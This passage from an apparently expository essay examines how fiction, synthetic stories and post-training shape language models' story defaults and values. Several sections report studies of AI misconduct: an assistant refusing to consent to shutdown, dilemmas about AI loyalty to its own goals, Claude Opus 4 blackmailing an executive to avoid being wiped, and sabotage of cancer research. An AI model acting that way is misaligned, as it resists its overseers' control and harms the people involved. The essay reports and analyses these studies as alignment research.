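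The pattern may also come from synthetic documents, which one model writes to train another model or a later version of itself. If an earlier model tended to write reconciliations, a model trained on its stories may do the same. Post-training can add the pattern by rewarding answers that contain it, or through stories among its examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants pick up traits from human characters in such stories, most strongly from characters who resemble the assistant. Or the user's prompt may ask for the pattern. Several causes can work together, for example if novels supply the scene and post-training makes the model choose it nearly every time.

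### Changing the genre in the prompt

The simplest test changes only the genre named in the prompt. Suppose a model writes 100 stories for each of three prompts, and a character forgives a jealous partner in 90 of the "love stories", 85 of the "stories about a couple" and 20 of the "crime stories about a couple". The words "love story" then have little effect, because forgiveness is almost as common when the prompt names no genre. If the count for "stories about a couple" were 30 instead of 85, those words would account for most of the forgiveness in the love stories. Neither result would show whether the model learned how romances end from the novels themselves or from reviews and blurbs.

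One objection to many studies of defaults is that a user who asks for a love story is also asking for the genre's conventions. This is fair for happy endings, because romance readers expect a reconciliation and a model that writes one is following instructions. But the genre doesn't determine whether the lovers are a man and a woman, who pursues whom, or whether jealousy counts as proof of love. Published romances differ on all of these, so if a model nearly always makes the same choice when the user hasn't specified one, the request alone can't explain it.

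Models also have narrow defaults when the prompt names no genre. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Half the stories had a lighthouse, which no storytelling convention requires.

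Rewording the prompt may not remove such sameness. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, and found that the models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor changing the temperature meaningfully reduced the similarity. The paper compared whole narratives rather than the couples in them, so a more specific instruction might still change who falls in love.

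### Comparing a base model with its chat model

A researcher can test whether post-training changed the pattern by comparing a chat model with the base model it was trained from, if the developer has published both. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models Beguš tested probably differed in both pretraining and post-training, so we can't tell from her results which stage produced GPT-4's same-sex couples. Because a base model only continues text, it is better to give both models the beginning of a story than an instruction to write one.

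Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, did this with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They cut published stories at four points, between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through, and had the base model and three post-trained versions continue them. A program then labelled the main emotion of each sentence. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the approximate shares were:

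| Sentences labelled | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the fully post-trained model wrote far less. Warmth and sadness changed relatively little after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages seem to have made the stories calmer without making them much more affectionate.

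This is better evidence than Elkins had for her suggestion that safety training and preference signals discourage conflict, because all four versions share the same pretraining. It doesn't show that safety training in particular was responsible. Li and colleagues' percentages also don't support their claim that post-training left the model further from human authors than the base model was. For conflict, the base model was 27 points above human authors and the final model was 12.5 points below them. The final model was also closer to human authors on surprise, and the two models were about equally far from them on neutral sentences.

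Some of the first change may also come from the prompt format, because the base model received only the story, while the other versions received the story and an instruction in a chat format. The later versions all used the same format, but the variation in style between their stories still fell, from 84 per cent of the human level after the first stage to 52 per cent at the end.

Three other model families changed in the same direction. In Qwen2.5, for example, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 67.6 to 38.9 per cent, close to the human authors' 41 per cent. These figures don't measure whether post-training changes who falls in love. A researcher could test this by cutting love stories off just before the second lover appears and recording what kind of person each version of the model introduces.

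A pattern already in the base model may not have come from human writing. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on biases such as adopting an answer suggested in the prompt. Four of the five base models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their post-trained counterparts. Qwen's base model was the exception. This may be because its developers used earlier assistant models to filter and write parts of its pretraining data, but the comparison couldn't test this. If a base model like this one always forgives Martin, it may have learned that from a chat model's stories.

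### Saved versions and when values settle

Developers save copies of a model during training, and a researcher can run the same test on each copy to see when a pattern appears. If novels are mixed with other text throughout pretraining, the timing is weak evidence of the pattern's source. It is more useful when the mixture changes. For example, OLMo 3's developers used more carefully filtered text for the last tenth of the pretraining computation. If pardons became much more common at that point, the new mixture would be a likely cause.

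Few models allow this kind of study. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three models with open pretraining data, but the researchers had saved versions and post-training data for only one of them, OLMo 3.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and saved versions during training. They asked each version 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. From these labels they calculated how far the average probability of each stance moved, and how early in training it came close to its highest or lowest point.

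Most of the change in the models' answers came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example conversations. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models, neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to their peak within the first 9 per cent of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The data leaned the same way. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. People usually train on these collections to make models follow instructions, so a model can acquire values from data that nobody chose to teach values.

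Bhatia and colleagues report that the next stage, preference training, caused little or no change with two standard datasets, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. However, one of the three algorithms they tried raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had added on immigration, so their summary is slightly too strong. When they used 9,453 new pairs whose answers took opposite stances, one algorithm raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly changed it.

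A model's stated views on public issues can settle early in post-training and still change later if the preference data clearly favor one position. The study did not test views on love and family, so it is uncertain whether the same is true of them. It also did not try to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A model might learn its position on immigration from example conversations and its idea of a marriage proposal from novels.

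### Searching the training data

With an open corpus, a researcher can look for the text behind a pattern. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The program splits the output into tokens.
2. For each token that begins a word, it finds the longest run starting there that also occurs in the corpus. A sorted index of the corpus makes this fast.
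3. It trims the matches so that they don't break words.
4. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

In a short biography of Celine Dion, the tool found runs of words such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Matching runs like this works better for tracing facts and memorised sentences than for tracing plots. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool did badly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts a match. New character names would interrupt matches in a story in the same way, leaving the tool to match only stock expressions like "for a long time".

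For plots, it is more useful to count a feature in the output and in each possible source. Hamilton and Mimno did this for their 11 words. They compared the generated stories with 2,700 contemporary novels and with OLMo 3's training data, whose fiction they picked out with a classifier. The figures are occurrences per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Stories in post-training |
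|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The 11 words are far less common in all of the sources than in the generated stories. Even among the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053, or just under 4 per cent, contained any of them. The share rose by stage, from 3.0 per cent in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 per cent in preference training and 10.9 per cent in the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

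Reward-based training can turn a rare kind of story into a default. In one common form, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its earlier version. Suppose that all stories of one kind earn $\Delta r$ more than all the others. In the ideal solution, the odds of that kind of story become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

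If 4 per cent of a model's stories have a lighthouse and $\Delta r$ is five times $\beta$, the odds grow about 148-fold and the share rises to 86 per cent. This example only illustrates the mechanism, because Hamilton and Mimno did not measure rewards. They speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so towards harmless lighthouse keepers.

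Counting how often a pattern appears in a corpus isn't enough to establish why a model defaults to it. If a model puts a man and a woman in 99 per cent of its love stories, it may have learned the pattern from novels or from a few thousand post-training stories that happened to earn high rewards.

### Estimating the influence of single documents

Influence functions are a more direct way to connect an output to its sources. They estimate how a model would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. A researcher chooses a quantity $f$, such as the log-probability that Ruth lets Martin in, and calculates for each document $z$

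$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the numbers the model has learned, and $L(z,\theta)$ is its loss on the document. The gradients, marked $\nabla$, measure how $f$ and this loss respond to small changes in those numbers. $H$ describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves around their present values, and so how much each change would raise that loss. A positive score means more weight on the document should make the pardon more likely. Since $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, researchers approximate it.

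*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the passages that most influenced this answer were largely science fiction. In the top-ranked passage, a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* novels. Another describes a man close to death in a desert. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's answer.

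Fiction was not always the main influence. In two other tests, where the assistant planned to make paperclips without limit or said it wanted power, the passages that most influenced the largest model were almost entirely articles about the dangers of AI. These results concern how a model plays an AI character, so they can't show whether the human couples it writes about also come from novels.

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence for pretrained models, so their scores leave out anything post-training contributed to the assistant. They could search only part of the corpus, and they found that influence was usually spread over many passages. A passage scored highly only if text related to the prompt came before text related to the answer, so a novel that opens with the pardon and tells of the jealous scene in flashback might score close to zero.

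Later work has raised doubts about these estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a model's parameters can change without changing its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Under the Influence* (2026), the first systematic test on pretraining data, found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. A list of influential passages for the pardon scene could therefore include hospital dramas that share only its tone.

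Simple keyword search does better than methods for estimating a training document's influence on some benchmarks and worse on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). The surest check is to retrain the model without the supposedly influential documents, but the computing time adds up quickly. Retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar. Influence estimates are therefore most useful for choosing which documents to remove in such a test.

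### Separating fiction from post-training

An experiment with two base models can measure the effects of both fiction and post-training. Suppose a researcher trains one base model with fiction and the other with true accounts of relationships instead, then gives both the same post-training. Each model continues the scene at Ruth's door before and after post-training, from the same text in the same format. Martin is forgiven in 30 per cent of the continuations by the model without fiction before post-training, and in 50 per cent afterwards. For the model with fiction, the figures are 50 and 70 per cent. In this example, fiction adds 20 percentage points at both stages, and post-training adds 20 points for both models.

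The effects could also depend on each other, which statisticians call an interaction. If $F$ is the share of pardons with fiction and $N$ the share without it, the interaction is

$$(F_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{after}})-(F_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

The table compares this result with two others, all invented:

| Outcome | No fiction, before | No fiction, after | Fiction, before | Fiction, after | Interaction |
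|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Post-training overrides fiction | 30% | 68% | 50% | 70% | −18 |
| Post-training amplifies fiction | 30% | 32% | 50% | 85% | +33 |

In both of the first two rows, the share for the model trained with fiction rises from 50 per cent in the base model to 70 per cent in the chat model. A researcher who compared only those two models would see the same result in both rows. But removing the novels would lower the chat model's share by 20 points in the first row and by 2 in the second. In the last row, neither fiction nor post-training is enough alone. Post-training adds 2 points without fiction and 35 with it, so we can't attribute a set percentage of the pattern to novels.

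An interaction can also appear because percentages stop at 100. An increase from 30 to 50 per cent multiplies the odds of a pardon by 2.33. If post-training had already raised the share without fiction to 90 per cent, multiplying the odds by the same amount would bring it only to 95.5 per cent. Fiction's effect would seem to fall from 20 percentage points to 5.5, although it had changed the odds just as much. The researcher should therefore report both the percentage-point change and the odds ratio.

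Interactions also take more runs to detect than simple differences because they combine four averages instead of two. The earlier estimate of eight base models per corpus for a 6-point difference would become about 16 for a 6-point interaction. Fewer would be enough if base models with unusually high rates of forgiveness for Martin still had unusually high rates after post-training.

Some real experiments fill in part of such a table. The two BERT models, one trained with novels and one without, provide only the figures from before later training. The Norwegian project's benchmark scores cover both stages, but for copyrighted text of all kinds rather than fiction alone.

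*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a full two-by-two experiment on a different subject, cognitive biases. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three runs per combination, and measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with 90 per cent survival to one with 10 per cent mortality. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fall into groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014.

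The groups are loose even at the highest of these scores, but versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers trained showed the same pattern. The result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Isolating the effect of fiction would require base models that differ only in whether their pretraining text included novels.

Itzhak and colleagues trace biases mainly to the base model, while Bhatia and colleagues trace stances mainly to post-training. Both can be right, because the example conversations used in post-training often take a position on immigration but rarely involve survival rates. The advice a model gives Ruth might then depend mostly on post-training, which includes many conversations with people asking for help. The plots of the love stories it writes might depend mostly on pretraining, though post-training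 seems to have made lighthouse keepers a default from only a few thousand stories.

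## Training models on stories written to teach values

Researchers can also choose a value, collect or write stories that teach it, and train a model on them. If the model changes in the intended direction and a similar model trained on other text doesn't, something about the stories probably caused the change. Some developers now do this to improve their assistants, so there is better causal evidence about the effects of these stories than about the effects of novels. But nearly all of that evidence concerns how a model behaves in the role of an AI, which may have little to do with how it predicts jealous lovers or quarrelling families will behave.

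### Fables and a comic strip

Riedl proposed in 2016 that machines learn values, norms, customs and etiquette from fiction, a process he called machine enculturation. He argued that nobody can write all of these rules down. His examples of stories that teach them include the tale of George Washington confessing to chopping down a cherry tree, and children's books that explain what to expect at the doctor's. In an early trial of the idea, Harrison and Riedl paid people to write simple accounts of everyday activities and rewarded a program for acting in similar ways.

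Commissioning new stories is expensive, and existing ones rarely come with labels showing which actions are good. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, found an exception in *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Two boys face the same situation, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus always behaves badly. In an invented example, Goofus takes his sister's bicycle without asking and Gallant asks first. The researchers could therefore label every action as good or bad by checking which boy did it.

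The researchers used strips from 1995 to 2017, because manners had changed since the strip began, and replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a program couldn't use the names as a shortcut. This gave them 1,387 sentences. They trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. They then tried the programs on two collections of plot events that crowdworkers had labelled as normative (in line with social norms) or not. One collection came from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and the other from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*.

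| Program | Comic strip | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the strip | 90.8% | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained on the strip | 84.6% | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with extra training on the new collection | | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, with extra training on the new collection | | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| Always giving the more common label | about 51% | about 74% | about 63% |

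The last row, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows much weaker transfer than the raw accuracy suggests. BERT's 74.1 per cent accuracy on *Plotto* is no better than giving every event the same label. Some of what it learned did carry over, since its answers correlated with the true labels (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it scored highly on the new collections only after training on their labels.

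Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time, less often than BERT. This doesn't mean BERT understood manners better than they did, because it was trained on almost 700 labelled sentences from the same strip and could learn the cartoonists' habits as well as their values.

Frazier and colleagues also asked the crowdworkers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is closer to asking what is common than what is right. A husband searching his wife's desk, for example, may not be surprising in a plot handbook from the 1920s. The researchers also discarded events the workers disagreed on, 345 out of 900 from *Plotto* and 355 out of 800 from the science fiction. Martin's pardon would probably have been among them. Even if it had been kept, the programs processed one sentence at a time, so they would not have had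 the earlier pages needed to judge whether "She let him in" describes something good or bad.

The researchers accept that the strip teaches American norms and that someone could swap the labels to teach the opposite. On its own, the classifier only identifies behaviour that fits the strip's norms. The researchers intended it as a starting point for other systems, which could use it to prefer some actions over others.

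Later datasets are larger but leave the same gap. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) provides three million model-written fables with morals and suggests using them to study how models learn moral concepts. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained models on descriptions of everyday situations, with rules of thumb about how to behave. These situations are much closer to family life than most work on AI values, but they aren't fiction, and the models were tested on giving moral judgements and rules, which a model can do without acting on them.

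### Good and bad AIs in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that stories and other documents can shape a model's behavior. They tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AIs makes it behave badly when told that it is an AI. Their models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, with only the text about AI differing between them.

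The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or negatively portrayed intelligent non-humans, such as the computer Hal. They replaced the removed documents, which made up 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data, with other text from the same corpus. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One set of synthetic documents showed AIs taking *misaligned* actions, meaning actions that served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions, while the other showed AIs taking aligned ones.

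The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers based 2,671 dilemmas on articles and similar sources, and had other models write roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these dilemmas. They used the remaining dilemmas, which came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the effect extended to new situations.

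The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The columns for chat models use the dilemmas from articles. "With instruction" means the researchers told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | Chat model, no instruction | Chat model, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
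| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Negative documents at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Positive documents at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The positive documents had by far the clearest effect. They reduced misaligned choices almost as much on the textbook dilemmas as on those the documents had covered, and most of the reduction remained after post-training. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

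The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent could come from models with hardly any preference. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to choose an option by its position. Because the researchers presented the options in both orders, this habit pushes the score towards 50, so some of the gap between this model and the filtered one may reflect trouble with the test format. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent did not appear on the textbook dilemmas. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each mixture, at about $35,000 a run, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

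Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read negative documents throughout base training made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing many examples of bad conduct early on may make it easier for later training to suppress it, though they did not test this. When a model read negative documents only at the end of base training, post-training reduced its misaligned choices, but it still made more of them than the model trained on ordinary text.

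This makes it harder to predict how a corpus full of possessive heroes would affect a model. It might make a base model predict possessiveness and still make it easier to train the chat model to object to it. Counting bad behaviour in the training text, or testing only the base model, could therefore give the wrong idea of how the chat model will behave.

### The part played by fiction

The documents in this experiment included science fiction and film summaries as well as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters, so the fall to 9 per cent can't be credited to stories. A supplementary test that used only fiction had disappointing results.

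For one mixture, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction to include a benevolent AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These 5,219 texts contained about 880 million tokens. The other mixture had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special marker instead of a name. Each set made up 1 to 2 per cent of the text in the last stage of base training. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents written to match the dilemmas did.

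When the researchers told a story-trained model that it was the being from the stories, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. But the story-trained models also had AI-related text filtered out of their other training data, and filtering alone had lowered the misalignment rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the stories added.

Fiction may have done badly because most of its words describe scenery, plot and other characters. Little of a novel like Huckleberry Finn concerns a decision comparable to whether an AI should resist shutdown, whereas an article about an AI that accepts shutdown discusses little else. The targeted documents also resembled the test more closely. A fairer comparison would put the same decisions into both formats and train each model on the same number of decisions and words. So far, the result shows only that loosely related novels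 are an inefficient way to teach a model how to behave in AI dilemmas.

### Anthropic's stories about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more success with fiction. They wanted to correct a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one test, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude can accept the decision or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version of the research for the public.

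For the first story experiment, the researchers asked a base model to write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were plainly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary example conversations so that it could act as an assistant. This model misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than one trained only on the conversations.

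The comparison lacks a third model trained on 14 million tokens of unrelated stories. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI's good character and how much from training on extra fiction before the conversations. Even neutral stories can shift a model's choices, as *Story Imprinting* found in a different setting.

The better-known result, a fall in the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, comes from training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The drop can't be attributed to the stories alone, because a corpus made up mostly of such documents also lowered the rate, from over 60 to 25 per cent in one experiment. In general, more text produced less blackmail, up to about 350 million tokens.

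Better evidence for stories comes from an experiment that added about 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, to the existing documents. These stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration described the character's thoughts and feelings, so the training text included the reasons for its actions. Compared with the documents alone, the mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by factors of 1.3 to 3. Adding more documents had also helped, so some of this gain could have come from the extra text. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well as stories about good mental health.

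Other training in the same project supports the idea that reasons matter. When Claude Sonnet 4 trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Versions of the examples that explained the assistant's values reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, had the same effect. The conversations show that training on advice to people can change how a model acts as an AI, though they weren't stories. Whether stories about a good AI improve advice to people like Ruth has not yet been tested.

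The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. That record doesn't show what effect the stories had, because the company changed several parts of its training at once and also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test.

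### The character's name and the role of science fiction

In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, the researchers called the AI in the scenario either Claude or one of several randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, though it still did so fairly often as Claude.

The researchers interpret this as a difference between two characters. In their view, post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but giving the AI another name made the scenario resemble the opening of a drama, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such situations. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that training an assistant to be considerate may do little to change the people in its love stories, since a human character may show even less of Claude's good behaviour than an AI with a different name.

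Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction, but the name effect does not establish this. They did not remove science fiction from the pretraining data or trace the blackmail to particular books. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that earlier expectations affect the model's behavior where post-training has gaps, and that better documents can change those expectations.

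The press often reported the inference as a finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the company's broader claim about "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include news, forum posts and warnings from safety researchers.

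Training on good stories could reduce blackmail regardless of where the model learned it. A threat to reveal an affair is a familiar device in crime fiction, and a model could combine it with a goal of avoiding shutdown without training on stories about blackmailing computers. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer to testing the company's explanation, but their filter removed nonfiction about AI along with the novels. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates linked one answer, about shutdown, to science fiction and two others to articles about AI risk. To isolate the effect of science fiction, a researcher would have to train models with and without it while keeping the articles and the stories about human blackmailers in both training sets.

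### Learning from human characters

For these results to apply to love and family, a model would first have to learn from human characters. *Story Imprinting* provides the best evidence that it can. The researchers further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with everyday matters, such as a trip or a parenting decision. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

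No character in these stories was an AI, and the test conversations covered new situations. The model had apparently learned a way of reacting to insults that it could express in different words. A model might similarly learn to respond to jealousy with reassurance from thousands of stories in which patient partners do so.

The assistant could also pick up attitudes that no character stated. In another experiment, the helpers in the stories gave equally good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested either pleasure or reluctance. After training on the stories of pleasure, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 66 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after neutral stories and 16 per cent after stories of reluctance. A novelist who shows Ruth's shoulders relax as Martin comes in might therefore teach a model something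 that it couldn't learn from her words.

The experiments also changed the assistant's moral views. In one set of stories, characters argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first, and objects such as sweatshirts linked them to particular universities. The assistant tended to adopt the view of characters from elite universities. It gave future-focused answers 54.8 per cent of the time when those characters defended that view, 21.1 per cent when they defended the opposite, and 27.5 per cent when the characters' universities had no connection with their views.

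A second test from the same experiment shows why a control is necessary. Before training, GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity over a present-focused one 16.3 per cent of the time. It chose that charity 69.2 per cent of the time after training on stories with random universities, and 71.8 per cent after training on stories with elite future-focused characters. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would have credited almost the whole change to the characters' status.

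### What would have to carry over to love and family

The stories in *Story Imprinting* are 500 to 1,000 words long and have no clear plot, and together they repeat one planted trait thousands of times. Most were also presented in training as an assistant's reply to a request for a story. A novel, by contrast, follows many characters, and its readers may disagree about whom to admire. The poor results from the rewritten novels suggest that these features could weaken the lesson considerably, though those novels were meant to teach how an AI behaves rather than how a husband behaves.

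A model can also adopt some characters' habits more than others'. When helpful characters talked about bees after someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows, the assistant talked about bees in about 50 per cent of conversations and crows in about 10 per cent. In a love story, the assistant might therefore take after patient, forgiving Ruth more than Martin. Avoiding violent or possessive heroes would then not be enough, because stories in which kind people put up with such heroes could teach an assistant to recommend the same patience, even if it never learned to be jealous.

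No published experiment appears to have trained a model on stories about love or family and then measured the advice it gave or the couples it wrote about, so this is speculation. Even *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used synthetic documents to teach compassion for animals, had the model read examples of an AI giving the compassionate answer.

What a model learns about one kind of conduct may also not carry over to others. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality questionnaire with questions about everyday human conduct, such as whether to destroy someone's business in revenge. The positive documents, which were about trustworthy AIs, lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure. These include agreeableness, so the models had evidently not become much warmer in general. Post-training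 removed most of the differences.

Later training can also override what a model learns from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter when choosing ships. They then trained it on 8,192 practice decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice decisions with ones that favoured money over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

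The charter had seven rules. In another test, the practice decisions covered five of them, and Baines and colleagues measured how often the model followed the other two. Reading about the charter raised that rate from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. These gains are useful, but neither model followed the two rules reliably. Similarly, stories about honesty between spouses might have only a limited effect on how a model handles a secret between sisters, and a few later examples of soothing advice could override that effect. The task was deliberately artificial, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for values that appear throughout a model's other training data.

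The timing of this training may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added first-person reflections on values to documents from the start of pretraining. This worked better than adding them at the end, which did not shift the models' value priorities. Tice and colleagues found larger effects on base models from documents added at the end, but they measured choices in AI dilemmas. Novels normally appear throughout pretraining, so briefly training a finished model on stories may be a poor guide to how large numbers of romance novels affect a model during pretraining.

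A story in the prompt can also affect a model's moral judgement. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that long negative narratives in the prompt made most of the models it tested less accurate on questions about human moral scenarios. Researchers studying what a model has learned from training on stories should therefore test it in new conversations that don't include those stories.

### An experiment with the same plot and different narration

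*Story Imprinting* generated dialogue first and added narration afterwards. This method would suit an experiment on love stories because it can separate depicting an act from endorsing it. A researcher could write thousands of scenes in which a woman forgives a partner who pursued her out of jealousy, then give the same dialogue three kinds of narration. Only the first would endorse the forgiveness, by showing that she is relieved and that the couple's life improves. The second would make clear that she is afraid, and the third would report only what happens.

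The researcher would train copies of one model on each version and ask them for advice about a partner like Martin. Suppose the original model advises taking him back in 20 per cent of its answers, and the figure rises to 35 per cent after the neutral stories, 50 per cent after the approving ones and 30 per cent after the fearful ones. Half of the 30-point rise after the approving stories also appears after the neutral ones. That half may come from reading about pardons or simply from training on stories. Training another copy on stories about something else would help to tell which. The 20-point gap between the approving and fearful versions comes from how the narrator presents the pardon.

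The same models should also write love stories from an open prompt. If approving narration changes their advice but not their plots, they have learned how the assistant should respond to jealousy, but not to excuse it by default in fiction. If only the plots change, they have learned a pattern for stories that doesn't carry over to the character that talks to users.

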